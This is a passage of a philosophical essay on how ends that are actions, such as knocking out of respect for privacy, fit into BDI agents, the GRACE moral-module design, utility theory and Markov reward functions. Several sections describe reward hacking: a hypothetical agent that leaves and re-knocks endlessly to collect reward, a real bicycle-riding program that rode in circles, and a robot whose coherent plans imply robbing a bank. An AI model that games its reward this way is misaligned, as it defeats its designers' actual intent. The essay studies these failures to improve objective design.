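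BDI agents can also choose terrible means to harmless goals. Van Zee and colleagues represent an intention as an action paired with a time, such as buying food now or buying cleaning equipment later. They require that an agent be able to carry out all its intentions together. In their example, a robot can afford the food or the equipment but not both. If it can buy both only by robbing a bank in between, its beliefs and intentions together may imply that it will rob the bank. These plans are coherent, so ruling out the robbery requires a different type of rule.

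Jahn, Muskalla and colleagues, in *Breaking Up with Normatively Monolithic Agency with GRACE* (2026), propose a design that could supply such rules. GRACE isn't a BDI agent, but a programmer could place one inside it. Its three main parts are a moral module that determines which types of action are permissible, a decision-making module that selects the most effective action of a permissible type, and a guard that blocks any action that isn't of a permissible type.

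The moral module reasons from facts that count for or against doing something. Jahn and colleagues illustrate this with an AI therapist that starts with rules to protect private information and to follow a patient's wishes. A patient writes that he is going to the park and will hurt himself. The module treats his location as private and permits only actions that protect it, so the therapist does nothing to help. A human adviser then corrects the module by adding a rule that a foreseeable risk of harm is a reason to report the risk, and that this reason outweighs privacy. Next time, the patient adds that he doesn't want anyone to intervene. The module has no rule for whether the risk of harm also outweighs his wishes, so it permits either response, and the decision-making module chooses between them. If that module chooses to report the risk by phone, the guard checks that the number belongs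 to an emergency service.

The guard checks whether calling this number counts as reporting the risk, which is close to the constitutive question of whether knocking and waiting counts as respecting a friend's privacy. Jahn and colleagues say that we have reasons to "respect privacy", not to produce a particular string of text. GRACE therefore needs a way to recognise a particular action as an instance of a more general type, and a BDI agent's plan library has no separate place for this.

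GRACE can also require actions. If reporting the risk is the only type of action that the moral module permits, the therapist has to report it, whether or not this serves the goals of the therapy. Reporting may then be a non-instrumental end for the system as a whole, but the part that chooses the action treats the requirement as a limit imposed from outside, and Jahn and colleagues make it optional for the moral module to pass on its reasons. The woman's reason for knocking, by contrast, also guides how she knocks. If her friend were asleep after a night shift, the same respect would lead her to knock softly or come back later, without needing a new rule for each case.

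In Kant's terms, the moral module tests acts, not maxims. A therapist that keeps a secret out of respect for a patient and one that does so to keep the patient paying would both pass, because the module examines what the therapist does and not its end in doing it. That is probably the right design for containing a dangerous system, where preventing a betrayal matters more than understanding a motive. The module is a new and quite sophisticated kind of constraint. It does even less for the pianist, since it might permit her to play the sonata, but she would still need a goal from somewhere else to make her sit down.

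## Stating the end in a utility function

A BDI programmer can choose between several types of goal, but an economist modeling the pianist can only assign a number to each outcome. The economist can still assign a number to an end that isn't a later state of the world, because almost anything can count as an outcome, including the playing of a sonata. Most of the problems below come from this freedom in defining outcomes.

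### The von Neumann-Morgenstern theorem

In the 1940s, the mathematician John von Neumann and the economist Oskar Morgenstern worked out when numbers can represent an agent's preferences between gambles. Below, A ≼ B means that the agent likes B at least as much as A, and A ~ B means that she is indifferent between them. The expression pA + (1 − p)B stands for a gamble that gives her A with probability p and B otherwise. Von Neumann and Morgenstern relied on four axioms:

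| Axiom | In symbols | In words |
|---|---|---|
| Completeness | A ≼ B or B ≼ A | She can compare any two options |
| Transitivity | If A ≼ B and B ≼ C, then A ≼ C | Her preferences don't go round in circles |
| Continuity | If A ≼ B ≼ C, then pA + (1 − p)C ~ B for some p from 0 to 1 | Some gamble between the worst and the best is exactly as good as the option in the middle |
| Independence | For any C and any p above 0, A ≼ B if and only if pA + (1 − p)C ≼ pB + (1 − p)C | Adding the same chance of the same thing to both options doesn't change which she prefers |

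They proved that an agent's preferences satisfy all four axioms if and only if some function u assigns numbers to outcomes in such a way that

A ≼ B exactly when EU(A) ≤ EU(B), where EU(A) = Σ pₖ u(Oₖ).

Here the Oₖ are the possible outcomes of A and the pₖ are their probabilities.

The proof constructs the utilities by giving the best outcome 1 and the worst 0. Continuity implies that any other outcome is exactly as good as some gamble between these two, and the outcome's utility is the chance of the best outcome in that gamble. Independence lets us replace each prize in a complicated gamble with the simple gamble that matches it, so every gamble reduces to one between the best and worst outcomes. The chance of the best outcome in this reduced gamble is the original gamble's expected utility, and the agent prefers whichever gamble has the higher chance.

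Suppose the pianist could spend this evening playing the sonata, seeing a film or ironing, and prefers them in that order. We give the sonata 1 and the ironing 0. If she finds the film exactly as good as a three-quarters chance of the sonata and a one-quarter chance of ironing, the film gets 0.75. We could equally have given the sonata 5 and the ironing 1, and the film would then get 4. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Decision Theory* (2015) explains that only the relative sizes of the gaps between utilities are meaningful. We can say that the film is three-quarters of the way from ironing to the sonata, but not that she wants to play five times as much as she wants to iron, or that she wants to play more than her neighbour does.

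The theorem allows an outcome to be an activity itself, not only something the activity produces. For a musician, "I play the sonata this evening" can be an outcome and have the highest utility, but its utility would be the same if she were playing only to prepare for an exam.

### Savage's acts, states and outcomes

In real decisions we aren't given the probabilities. Leonard Savage's *The Foundations of Statistics* (1954) deals with this by distinguishing outcomes, states, and acts. Outcomes are whatever matters to the agent, states are features of the world that she can't control and may be uncertain about, and an act is a function that assigns an outcome to each state. In Savage's best-known example, discussed in Pollock's *Rational Choice and Action Omnipotence* (2002), a cook has broken five good eggs into a bowl and has to decide what to do with a sixth, which may be rotten.

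| Act | The sixth egg is good | The sixth egg is rotten |
|---|---|---|
| Break it into the bowl | Six-egg omelette | No omelette, and five good eggs wasted |
| Break it into a saucer | Six-egg omelette and a saucer to wash | Five-egg omelette and a saucer to wash |
| Throw it away | Five-egg omelette, and a good egg wasted | Five-egg omelette |

Savage proved that if the cook's preferences between acts satisfy certain axioms, she acts as if she had a probability P for each state and a utility u for each outcome, and ranked every act f by

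U(f) = Σ u(f(s)) · P(s), adding up over the states s.

This formula assigns utility only to outcomes. If the cook uses the saucer, her doing so appears in the outcome only as a saucer to wash. If she loved cracking eggs one-handed into a bowl, the formula would have no obvious place to record this, because cracking an egg is an act, not an outcome.

The example of the woman at her friend's door raises the same problem. Suppose she is certain that her friend is free and won't mind being disturbed. Whether she knocks or walks in, a minute later the two of them are talking. If outcomes include only what acts leave behind, knocking and walking in assign the same outcome to every state of the world, so by Savage's definition they are the same act. Pollock suggests saying that acts *have* such functions associated with them, not that they *are* functions. That is more sensible, but the formula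 would still give the two acts the same value. If knocking takes even a few seconds that she would like to save, then by the formula she should walk in.

### Putting the act into the outcome

The standard repair is to include the act in the description of the outcome. The woman then chooses between "we talk, and I knocked" and "we talk, and I walked in uninvited", and she can give the first a higher utility. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Moral Decision-Making Under Uncertainty*, an outcome can include the act itself as well as the agent's identity and motives. An outcome's utility can also represent how strong the reasons are for choosing it rather than how good it is, so she need not think that more knocking makes the world better.

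The repair also helps with acts that might fail. Pollock imagines someone who would enjoy going to a film more than staying at home with a book, but who thinks there is a 50 per cent chance of a bus strike. If we calculate the value of *going to the film*, we consider only what happens if he gets there, so the strike makes no difference. Decision analysts usually respond by evaluating *trying* to go. We can treat the pianist in the same way. Sitting down to play is the act, and playing the sonata well is one of its possible outcomes, along with playing it badly and being interrupted by the phone. (Pollock himself doubts that this is a general solution, because people can also fail to try.)

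It is easy to include too much in the outcome and describe a woman who promotes respect for privacy, as we did when we wrote her end as a desire. Even if we subtract 5 only for her own intrusions, she should walk in today if that would prevent three of them next month. We could count only today's intrusion, but tomorrow we would need a new function that counted only tomorrow's. A single function that discounted later intrusions very steeply would also get today's choice right, though it would wrongly imply that she hardly minds intruding next month.

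### Sen's fruit

The economist Amartya Sen used choices between fruit to show that people may care about more than what they end up with. Suppose a polite guest likes bigger fruit but doesn't want to take the biggest piece on offer. If a bowl has a small and a medium apple, she takes the small one, but if it also has a large apple, she takes the medium one.

She isn't indifferent between the small and the medium apple, so no utility function over apples fits both choices. The first choice requires u(small) > u(medium), and the second requires u(medium) > u(small). She also violates what the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy calls contraction consistency, the principle that an option acceptable among many alternatives should still be acceptable when we remove some of the others. Taking away the large apple makes the medium one unacceptable to her.

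A utility function over apples *together with the menu*, meaning the set of apples on offer, fits easily. Let the apples be worth 1, 2 and 3 in order of size, and subtract 5 for taking the largest on the menu:

| Menu | Small | Medium | Large |
|---|---|---|---|
| Small and medium | 1 | 2 − 5 = −3 | not available |
| Small, medium and large | 1 | 2 | 3 − 5 = −2 |

The guest now maximises utility both times. The function also predicts what she will choose from a new bowl. If we add a very large apple worth 4, she should take the large one.

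Sen calls what is left once a choice is over, such as the apple on the guest's plate, the *culmination outcome*. A *comprehensive outcome* also includes how it came about. In *Maximization and the Act of Choice*, Sen (1997) argues that people's preferences may depend on the process of choice, including who does the choosing, and that a suitable theory of maximising can allow for this. Recording the menu may not be enough to model the guest's politeness. If the host puts the largest apple on her plate, she can eat it with a clear conscience, so the model also has to record that she didn't pick it.

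Sen makes a similar point about a person on hunger strike and a person who can't get food. They may be equally undernourished, but only the hunger striker chose to go without food. Qizilbash (2021), in *On “Consequentialism” and the Capability Approach*, uses the distinction between culmination and comprehensive outcomes to explain why economists disagree about whether Sen is a consequentialist. If a consequentialist considers only outcomes, the answer depends on what an outcome can include. Whether it is fair to complain that a utility function ignores everything except results depends on this too. The complaint is fair for culmination outcomes, but comprehensive outcomes can include the woman's knock, the pianist's playing and the guest's restraint.

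### The trivial utility function

If there is no limit on what we may put into an outcome, however, any behaviour at all maximises some utility function. Let h* be the complete history of what actually happens, including everything the agent does, and define

u(h*) = 1, and u(h) = 0 for every other history h.

This function gives 0 to every history in which she acted differently, so she maximised it whatever she did, even if chance affected the results. We could write the same kind of function for a saint, a man who avoids the dentist while his tooth rots, or a stone rolling down a hill. It is useless for prediction because we can't write it down until we know what happened. The polite guest's function can be tested, since what the guest takes from the next bowl of fruit could prove it wrong.

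Redescribing outcomes can also make choices that seem to break the axioms fit them. In a problem devised by the economist Maurice Allais, someone draws one of 100 tickets. Most people prefer a certain $2,400 to a gamble that pays $2,500 on 33 tickets, $2,400 on 66 and nothing on one. If we replace the $2,400 on those 66 tickets with nothing in both options, most people prefer the gamble. This violates independence, because both options changed in the same way. But perhaps getting nothing is worse when you could have had $2,400 for certain, because you would regret having gambled. If we count "nothing, with regret" as a separate outcome, the violation disappears. That may well be the right description of some people. The worry is that a modeller could remove any violation by redescribing the outcomes.

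### Broome's argument

John Broome turned this worry into an argument against Humeans, which Mamou (2018) sets out and replies to in *Rational Preferences and Reindividuation of Relevant Alternatives in Decision Theory*. Broome's character Maurice would rather stay at home than go to Rome, go to Rome than go mountaineering, and go mountaineering than stay at home. His preferences seem circular, and this could cost him money. If he has a ticket to Rome, he should be willing to give it up to stay at home, then to go mountaineering instead of staying at home, and finally to pay a small fee to swap the mountaineering trip for his original ticket.

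Maurice replies that we have described his options wrongly. Staying at home when he could have gone mountaineering would make him look like a coward, and staying at home when he could have gone to Rome wouldn't. So there are two ways of staying at home, and his preferences form a line:

home (instead of Rome) ≻ Rome ≻ mountaineering ≻ home (instead of mountaineering)

Here ≻ means "is better than". Maurice may be right about himself, but if anyone can split an option in two whenever their preferences form a circle, transitivity no longer rules anything out.

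Broome concludes that there must be rational limits on which differences between outcomes count. One way to set them is to treat two outcomes as different only if they differ in a way that makes it rational to prefer one to the other. Another is to let people draw any distinctions they like, but require them to be indifferent between outcomes that don't differ in such a way. A moderate Humean thinks any preference is rational if it is consistent with the person's other preferences. Either rule would be awkward for this view, because both rules forbid some preferences whatever else the person prefers. But without such a rule, Broome says, a Humean has to accept any pattern of choices as rational.

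James Dreier, who also defends the rule about means, tried to save the moderate position by asking whether Maurice cares about the difference. We can ask Maurice to compare staying at home *instead of going to Rome* with going mountaineering. Nobody could offer him that choice, since turning down Rome and turning down mountaineering are different occasions, but he can still have a preference between the two. If cowardice is what bothers him, he should prefer staying at home. If he just hadn't noticed that his preferences form a circle, he is being irrational.

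Mamou objects that this test could give the wrong answer. Mauricette makes the same three choices as Maurice, but for her the option that changes is Rome. She loves the city, but going there when she could have stayed at home makes her homesick. She may well prefer mountaineering to staying at home even when the alternative to home is Rome, so she would fail Maurice's test although her choices make sense. I think Dreier could answer by testing the difference Mauricette says she cares about. As Mamou says, checking every possible comparison would be very demanding, but usually we wouldn't have to.

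Mamou replies that Broome asks too much of decision theory. A decision theorist always begins with a description of the problem and assumes that it includes everything the agent cares about. Maurice is irrational if the problem is described as having three options, but not if it is described as having four. He can't claim that both descriptions are complete, and we can't use decision theory to determine which one is. Moderate Humeans' view concerns preferences over outcomes that are already described, so they can accept limits on redescription. Those limits belong to a separate theory of how to represent decisions, which Mamou thinks we still need.

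This is a good defence of decision theory, but it doesn't settle Broome's question. Mamou admits that someone might still argue against Humeans within the theory of representation. The defence also helps modellers less, because they have to write the description and can't take it as given. But they can use a weaker rule than Broome's and distinguish two outcomes only if there is evidence, apart from the choice being explained, that the agent cares about the difference. We could ask the guest about manners, or see what she does when the host serves her. A Humean can accept this rule because it restricts modellers, not what people may rationally want. The economist Franz Dietrich and the philosopher Christian List have proposed a framework that would make the rule easier to apply. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, their models list the properties that an agent's preferences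 depend on. A modeller would have to write down "is the largest on offer", and could then apply it to every bowl.

### Acts that nobody could perform

Including acts in outcomes causes a more technical problem for Savage. To prove his theorem, he assumes that the agent has preferences over *every* function from states to outcomes. Some of these functions describe acts that no one could perform. For example, if one outcome is "I drink lemonade in hot weather", some functions assign that outcome to states in which the weather is cold.

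The more detail we include in outcomes, the more of these impossible acts there are. Suppose the states are that the friend is awake and that she is asleep, and one outcome is "I knock and wake her". Savage requires an act that leads to this outcome in both states, so the woman must have a preference about waking someone who is already awake. The polite guest would likewise have to rank an act that gave her "the medium apple, as the largest on offer" while a larger one was still in the bowl. Dreier doubts that such absurd acts do much harm. But if an agent's utilities depend on how she ranks acts she can't make sense of, it is hard to see how we could discover those utilities, or how she could use them to decide anything.

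Richard Jeffrey's version of the theory avoids this problem. Jeffrey treats acts, states and outcomes alike as propositions, which are things that can be true or false. "I knock" is then something the woman can find desirable, just like "we talk". How desirable a proposition p is depends on the different ways in which it could be true:

Des(p) = Σ Des(pᵢ) · P(pᵢ given p)

Here the pᵢ are separate cases that together cover p, such as "I knock and she answers" and "I knock and nobody answers". The agent ranks only propositions that she considers possible, so she never has to compare nonsensical acts.

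For ends that are actions, Jeffrey's theory seems to me the better choice. Its drawback is that an agent's preferences no longer determine her beliefs. Two probability functions can fit the same preferences but differ on which of two things is more likely. Economists who want to infer beliefs from choices alone find this unacceptable, but it matters less to someone who can also ask the woman whether she thinks her friend is asleep. Jeffrey's theory also has its own version of continuity, so it is no better at representing ends that allow no trade-offs at all.

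### Absolute constraints and small risks

Other ends can outweigh privacy. The woman would go straight in if she smelled smoke, and a utility function can represent this by giving her friend's safety much more value than knocking. Kant, by contrast, holds that a false promise is wrong whatever we would gain by it. An obvious way to represent this is to give false promises a very low utility.

Suppose we price a violation at −1,000,000, and an agent can gain a benefit worth 10 by doing something that has a probability p of being a violation. Doing nothing is worth 0. She goes ahead if

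10 − 1,000,000p > 0, that is, if p < 1/100,000.

So she accepts any risk of a violation below 1 in 100,000. If we lower the utility of a violation to −1,000,000,000, she accepts any risk below 1 in 100 million. Whichever number we choose, a large enough benefit will also persuade her to do something she is certain is a violation. The theorem uses ordinary numbers, so it doesn't allow a utility of minus infinity. Minus infinity wouldn't work anyway, because any nonzero chance of an infinite loss has an expected utility of minus infinity, so she couldn't distinguish a one-in-a-billion risk from a certainty.

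The underlying reason is continuity. Let A be making a false promise, B an ordinary day, and C an ordinary day on which she also finds ten pounds. Continuity requires some gamble between A and C that is exactly as good as B. If she won't accept any risk of A, no such gamble exists, because a gamble with no chance of A is just C, which is better than B, and a gamble with any chance of A is worse than B.

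Defenders of continuity point out that we take tiny risks of terrible outcomes all the time. Many people say that no chance of winning $10 would be worth any risk of death, yet they would cross a road to pick up a $10 note. This is a good argument about death, since most of us do accept some risk of it for convenience, but it has less force against someone who thinks that betraying a person cannot be traded against other things.

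Such a person could use a *lexical* ranking, which compares two acts first by their chance of being a violation and considers ordinary benefits only if they tie. This ranking gives up continuity, and no single number can represent it. Exact ties are also very rare, so ordinary benefits would almost never count. Huemer (2010), in *Lexical Priority and the Problem of Risk*, observes that almost anything you do might break a promise you have forgotten making. If you had to minimise that chance before considering anything else, you would constantly be checking for forgotten promises.

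The constraint could also apply only to acts that are *certain* to be violations, but then it would hardly ever apply. The remaining option is a threshold. Suppose an act is forbidden if the risk of a violation is above 1 per cent, and below this we may weigh the risk against the benefits. An agent considers two acts, each with an independent 0.8 per cent risk and large benefits. Each is permissible whether or not she does the other. But the chance that at least one is a violation is about 1.6 per cent, so doing both is forbidden. Huemer finds the same problem in criminal justice. If we may never knowingly punish an innocent person, and no single conviction is certain, a court that convicts on strong evidence may be acting permissibly each time. Yet we know the court system as a whole will punish some innocent people.

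Frank Jackson and Michael Smith raised this difficulty with the case of a skier who is about to start an avalanche that will kill ten people. We can save them only by shooting the skier, and we don't know whether he means to kill them. *Deontology, individualism, and uncertainty*, a 2008 reply to Jackson and Smith, considers how those who believe in such constraints could respond. They could say that a constraint protects each person separately, so we shouldn't add the risk to one person to the risk to another. This approach would make the threshold less paradoxical, though it is harder to apply to repeated small risks to the same person. Barrington (2022), in *Deontological decision theory*, mentions a related proposal to ignore sufficiently small chances of violating a duty. We would still need to know which chances are small enough, and whether we may keep ignoring them as they accumulate.

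A Kantian can also reply that Kant's test applies to maxims, and that an agent may know what she means to do even if she can't be certain what her act will cause. The man who promises to repay a loan knows whether he intends to. Huemer considers a similar defence, on which only *intended* harm to the innocent is absolutely forbidden, and finds two problems with it. We may not be completely certain of our own intentions, and we may not know whether the person we mean to harm is innocent. The second problem is serious for killing but hardly arises for false promises, since whether a promise is a lie doesn't depend on a hidden fact about the lender. A modeller can therefore exclude acts from the agent's options based on what she would intend by them, and use expected utility to choose among the rest. This is much like GRACE, where the moral module determines which acts are permissible before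 the decision-making module selects one.

### Incomplete preferences

Some ends are hard to fit into a utility function because people can't always compare them. Suppose a mathematician could spend next year on a deep problem in geometry or on a more useful one in statistics. She prefers neither, but she isn't indifferent between them. If she were, a small grant for one of them would settle the matter, and it doesn't. Her preferences are incomplete, so no single utility function can represent them.

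Economists who define preference as choice avoid this conclusion trivially. The mathematician has to do something next year, and whatever she does will count as what she preferred. Most philosophers take preferences to be judgements that explain choices, and on that view she can choose without having judged which option is better. Sen likewise notes that we may have to choose before we have finished judging. He distinguishes a *best* option, which is at least as good as every other, from a *maximal* one, which isn't worse than any other. The mathematician has no best option, but both problems are maximal, so she can reasonably choose either.

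If someone can't compare a geometry problem with a statistics problem, we can represent her with a set of utility functions, some of which rank geometry higher and some statistics. She prefers one option to another only if all the functions rank it higher, and she may choose any option unless another beats it on every function. A grant for the geometry problem raises its utility a little on each function, but not enough to overtake statistics on all of them. If she then chooses geometry, we should keep the functions that rank statistics higher, since she may still be unable to compare the two problems a year later.

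## Stating the end in a reward function

A utility function assigns a number to a whole outcome, whereas a reward function assigns one to each step an agent takes. To model the woman at her friend's door, a designer has to decide how much reward an agent in her place should get for knocking and for walking in, and how those rewards add up over many visits.

### The reward hypothesis and the Markov condition

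Reinforcement learning usually describes an agent's situation as a Markov decision process. At each step the agent is in some state and takes an action, which leads to a new state (perhaps with some randomness) and earns a reward. A *policy* is a rule for choosing an action in each state. The designer wants the agent to find the policy with the highest expected total

r₀ + γr₁ + γ²r₂ + …

where r₀, r₁ and so on are the rewards at successive steps. The discount factor γ, a number between 0 and 1, makes later rewards count for less.

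The computer scientist Richard Sutton's reward hypothesis is that we can think of any goal as maximising such a total. Bowling, Martin and colleagues (2022) point out in *Settling the Reward Hypothesis* that if intelligence is the ability to achieve goals, the hypothesis implies that solving reinforcement learning would be enough to build AI.

*On the Expressivity of Markov Reward* (Abel, Dabney and colleagues, 2021) describes a designer, Alice, who uses rewards to get a learning agent, Bob, to do a task. Alice has the task in mind before she chooses rewards to express it, so the hypothesis doesn't imply that a pianist plays in order to collect points. We then need to know whether Alice can always find rewards that express her task.

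Researchers usually require a reward function to be *Markov*, meaning that the reward depends only on the current state and action, and sometimes the next state, but not on anything earlier. Because the reward can depend on the action itself, the format doesn't exclude ends that are actions. For example, Alice can reward Bob for playing a bar of the sonata even if the room is exactly the same afterwards. Savage's formula had no obvious place for a reward attached directly to an action.

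How much the Markov condition excludes depends on what Alice puts into the state. Suppose she wants to penalize Bob for entering a room uninvited. If the state records only where Bob is standing, the reward can't depend on whether somebody called "come in" a moment ago, so the state also has to record whether he was invited. If she put Bob's whole history into the state, the condition would exclude nothing.

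### Paying for respect

If we reward respect for privacy in the obvious way, by giving Bob +1 for each respectful knock, his friend won't get much privacy. Suppose that it takes four steps to knock, go in, come out and close the door, and that nothing else earns a reward. With γ = 0.9, knocking once gives a discounted total of 1, while repeating the four steps forever gives 1 + 0.9⁴ + 0.9⁸ + …, or about 2.9. Bob will therefore leave as soon as his friend lets him in, so that he can knock again.

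In *The syntax and semantics of goals*, Abel and Ho (2026) describe a runner with the same problem. She hopes to finish the Boston marathon in under four hours, and to stay motivated she sets herself the goal of beating the previous day's time. If only improvements count, her best strategy is to keep slowing down so that she can improve again. Klassen (2016), in a lecture on *Policy invariance under reward transformations*, quotes a real case from Jette Randløv and Preben Alstrøm, who rewarded a bicycle-riding program for heading towards its goal but didn't penalise it for heading away. It rode in circles with a radius of 20 to 50 metres around its starting point.

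The paper that Klassen was presenting, *Policy invariance under reward transformations* (1999), is by Andrew Ng, Daishi Harada and Stuart Russell, and explains how to prevent such loops. The designer gives each state s a "potential" Φ(s), which might measure how close it is to the goal. A move from s to s′ then earns an extra reward of

γΦ(s′) − Φ(s)

so the runner gains when she gets faster and loses when she gets slower. If γ = 1, the extra rewards around any loop add up to zero. If γ is below 1 and the agent keeps going indefinitely, nearly everything cancels:

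[γΦ(s₁) − Φ(s₀)] + γ[γΦ(s₂) − Φ(s₁)] + γ²[γΦ(s₃) − Φ(s₂)] + … = −Φ(s₀)

The extra rewards change the value of every policy that starts in s₀ by the same amount, so they can't change which policy is best. Ng and his colleagues also proved that, apart from rescaling the original rewards, no other change is guaranteed to preserve the best policy in every environment.

Adding potentials would stop Bob's loop, but it wouldn't make him respectful. Suppose the original reward is only for talking to the friend, and Alice adds potentials to encourage knocking. Since potentials don't change the ranking of policies, Bob will still walk in if that starts the conversation sooner. Potentials are a good way to reward signs of progress, such as the runner's improvements towards a race she already cares about. But respecting a friend's privacy isn't progress towards something else, so Alice has to put it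 in the original reward.

A better solution is to give Bob no reward for knocking and penalize him for walking in uninvited. He then has no reason to leave and come back, or to look for doors to knock on, but he still knocks when he has something to ask. In ordinary cases he chooses as the woman does, although he might still intrude once now to prevent several intrusions later.

The same solution doesn't work for the pianist. If Alice charged Bob for every minute away from the piano, he would never leave it, and if she paid him for each bar, he would start the sonata again as soon as he finished it.

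### Two customers and one price

Kant's shopkeeper charges everyone the same price. Suppose he does so because he wants to treat his two customers alike, and he doesn't mind whether both pay the high price or both pay the low one. They come in alternately whatever he charges, so he serves each of them half the time. Let V(x, y) be his average reward per sale when he charges the first customer x and the second y. We can prove that no Markov reward function expresses his end:

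1. Let r₁(x) be the reward for charging the first customer x, and r₂(y) the reward for charging the second y. Because the rewards are Markov, neither can depend on what he charged the other customer.
2. So V(x, y) = ½r₁(x) + ½r₂(y).
3. With two prices, a and b, it follows that V(a, a) + V(b, b) = ½[r₁(a) + r₂(a) + r₁(b) + r₂(b)] = V(a, b) + V(b, a).
4. If both uniform policies were better than both mixed ones, V(a, a) + V(b, b) would have to be greater than V(a, b) + V(b, a). But the two sums are equal.

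Discounting replaces the two halves with other weights, but these still don't depend on his prices, so the argument works in the same way.

Alice could avoid the problem by rewarding the low price for both customers. Skalse and Abate (2024) note in *On the Limitations of Markovian Rewards* that for any deterministic policy, some Markov reward function makes it optimal. Alice only has to give a reward of 1 for each action the policy selects and 0 for every other action. But we learn as little about the agent's end from this reward function as from the utility function that can be constructed to fit any behaviour. Suppose a regulator forces the shopkeeper to charge the second customer the high price. Someone who wanted to treat his customers alike would raise the first customer's price too, but a model rewarded for low prices would not.

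Abel and colleagues proved a more general theorem about three ways Alice might specify a task: as a set of acceptable policies, a ranking of policies, or a ranking of trajectories, which are sequences of states and actions. For each, they showed that some tasks in some environments have no Markov reward function that expresses them. One such task is for a robot on a grid to always move in the same direction, whichever direction that is.

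Abel and Ho restate the theorem too strongly, as though every finite environment had such a task for sets of acceptable policies. In an environment with only one state, for example, Alice can assign a reward of 1 to each acceptable action and 0 to the rest.

The problem also arises outside contrived examples. Abel and colleagues generated random sets of acceptable policies, mostly in environments with four states and three actions, and found that Markov rewards could not express some of these sets in nearly every condition they tried. Failures became more common as the acceptable policies became less alike. They also found an efficient algorithm that Alice could use to construct a suitable reward function or determine that none exists.

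### Bowling's five axioms

Bowling and colleagues worked out exactly which goals a Markov reward function can express. They treat a goal as a set of preferences between histories, or between gambles over histories. A history is a finite sequence of observations and actions, so it is a comprehensive outcome in Sen's sense.

If these preferences satisfy the four von Neumann-Morgenstern axioms, there is a utility function u over histories. We can convert it into rewards by paying the agent, at each step t, the amount by which that step raises the utility of the history h so far:

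r(t; h) = u(h followed by t) − u(h)

So the reward hypothesis is trivially true of such preferences if rewards can depend on the whole history. But the agent may then have to remember everything that has happened to it.

For the reward to be Markov, the preferences must also satisfy a fifth axiom, which Bowling and colleagues call temporal γ-indifference. Let A and B be two ways in which things could go after a step t. If we put t in front of both, the difference in value between them has to change by a factor γ(t), which lies between 0 and 1 and depends only on t:

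u(t, then A) − u(t, then B) = γ(t) × [u(A) − u(B)]

Bowling and colleagues proved that a Markov reward function can express a set of preferences if and only if they satisfy all five axioms. (Their theorem lets the discount factor vary from step to step.)

The shopkeeper breaks the fifth axiom. Let A be charging the second customer the high price and B charging them the low one. He prefers A if he has just charged the first customer the high price, and B if he has just charged the first customer the low price. But under the axiom, the earlier act can only multiply the difference in value between A and B by a number that is never negative, which can't reverse his preference. His preferences may satisfy the other four axioms, so his end isn't incoherent. It depends on how two of his acts are related, and a Markov reward is assigned to each act separately.

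### Several objectives, risk and possibility

Skalse and Abate studied three kinds of task for an agent and asked when a Markov reward function would rank every policy correctly.

The first kind has several objectives. Suppose the mathematician's work gets separate scores for elegance, strength and clarity. Skalse and Abate proved that a single Markov reward can replace these scores only if the goal is to maximize a weighted sum of them. Except in trivial cases, such as when the same score is always the lowest, it can't replace them if she judges her year by its lowest score, wants as many scores as possible to reach a set minimum, or gives one score absolute priority.

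Attitudes to risk cause a similar problem. Someone might prefer a policy that reliably earns 5 to one that earns 11 or nothing with equal probability, even though the risky policy earns 5.5 on average. Economists can represent this preference by replacing the original utilities with ones that rise more slowly as the amounts get larger. Skalse and Abate showed that we can't do this with Markov rewards when γ is at least 0.5, because if two Markov reward functions put all conceivable trajectories in the same order, their totals can differ only by a constant and a change of scale.

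Skalse and Abate also introduced *modal* tasks, which depend on what an agent could do as well as on what it does. Their example is the instruction to always be *able* to return to the starting point. In any one environment, some Markov reward function ranks policies exactly as the instruction does, but no single function does so in every environment.

Respect for privacy is partly modal too. The woman's friend gets to decide who enters, so it matters that the friend could say no, even if she always says yes. Alice could list all the situations in a particular house in which the friend can still refuse, and reward Bob accordingly, but she would need a new list for each new house.

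Subramani, Williams and colleagues (2023), in *On The Expressivity of Objective-Specification Formalisms in Reinforcement Learning*, extended the work on multiple objectives and risk, starting from a 2023 version of Skalse and Abate's paper. They compared 17 ways of specifying an objective, not including modal tasks. One result concerns goals such as making an event at least 50 per cent likely, without caring whether it is any likelier than that. We can express such a goal by setting a threshold on an expected total, but not by giving each trajectory a score and maximising the average, because whatever the scores, a higher probability would then always be better or always be worse. Subramani and colleagues concluded that no method was both far more expressive than the others and easy to optimise.

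### Adding memory, constraints or programs

A reward function with memory solves the shopkeeper's problem. *Reward Machines* (2020) describes a device with a finite number of internal states, which change as events happen and determine the agent's reward. Alice could build one that records what the first customer paid and gives Bob a reward of 1 whenever the second customer pays the same. Both uniform policies would then earn 1 for each pair of customers, and both mixed policies would earn nothing.

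This doesn't contradict the proof, which assumed that the reward for one sale couldn't depend on the other. *Neural Reward Machines* (2024) notes that combining the machine's internal state with the environment's state makes the result Markov again. In effect, Alice has added the first customer's price to the state.

Memory can also help with risk. Bowling and colleagues describe an agent that randomly receives 0 or 1 and then chooses 0 or 1 itself. If it dislikes variation enough, it should choose whichever amount it didn't receive, which it can do only if the state records what it received.

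A reward machine can distinguish only histories that regular expressions can describe, so it can't count without limit. For instance, it couldn't reward Bob for returning exactly as many favours as he had received if that number had no upper limit.

Memory can't help with goals that break the first four axioms. For some of these goals, Alice can use a *constraint*, which tells Bob to maximise one total while keeping the average of another within a limit. Suppose Bob must keep his risk of intruding on someone to at most 1 per cent. A safe plan has a benefit of 1, and a risky plan has a benefit of 10 but a 2 per cent risk, so he prefers the safe one. But suppose he first tosses a coin and carries out his plan only if it lands heads. The risky plan now has a 1 per cent risk and an average benefit of 5, while the safe plan has an average benefit of 0.5, so he prefers the risky one. Bowling and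 colleagues use an example with this structure to show that constraints can break the independence axiom. Bob could not have these preferences if he only maximised a reward function.

Constraints therefore let Alice express more goals, but the woman's end may not be one of them. If the woman thought a 2 per cent risk of intruding was too high, she wouldn't think tossing a coin first made it acceptable.

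Hamidi and Deacon (2025), in *Illuminating the Three Dogmas of Reinforcement Learning under Evolutionary Light*, argue that many biological goals have the form of constraints. An animal dies if it gets too hot or too cold, so it needs to keep its temperature within limits rather than maximise it. The comparison is useful for respect, which is also more like a standard to meet than a score to increase. Their other argument is less convincing. They say that grass and grasshoppers succeed in different ways and neither is better, so evolution produces goals that can't be ranked. But our inability to rank two species doesn't show that any individual organism has goals it can't compare.

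The most flexible option is to let a program calculate the reward. A program can count without limit, and if Alice gives it a description of the house, it could also work out whether the friend can still refuse. That would remove the need for a new list each time. It wouldn't help much with the mathematician, because somebody would still have to write a program that recognises good mathematics.

### Reward as form, preference as meaning

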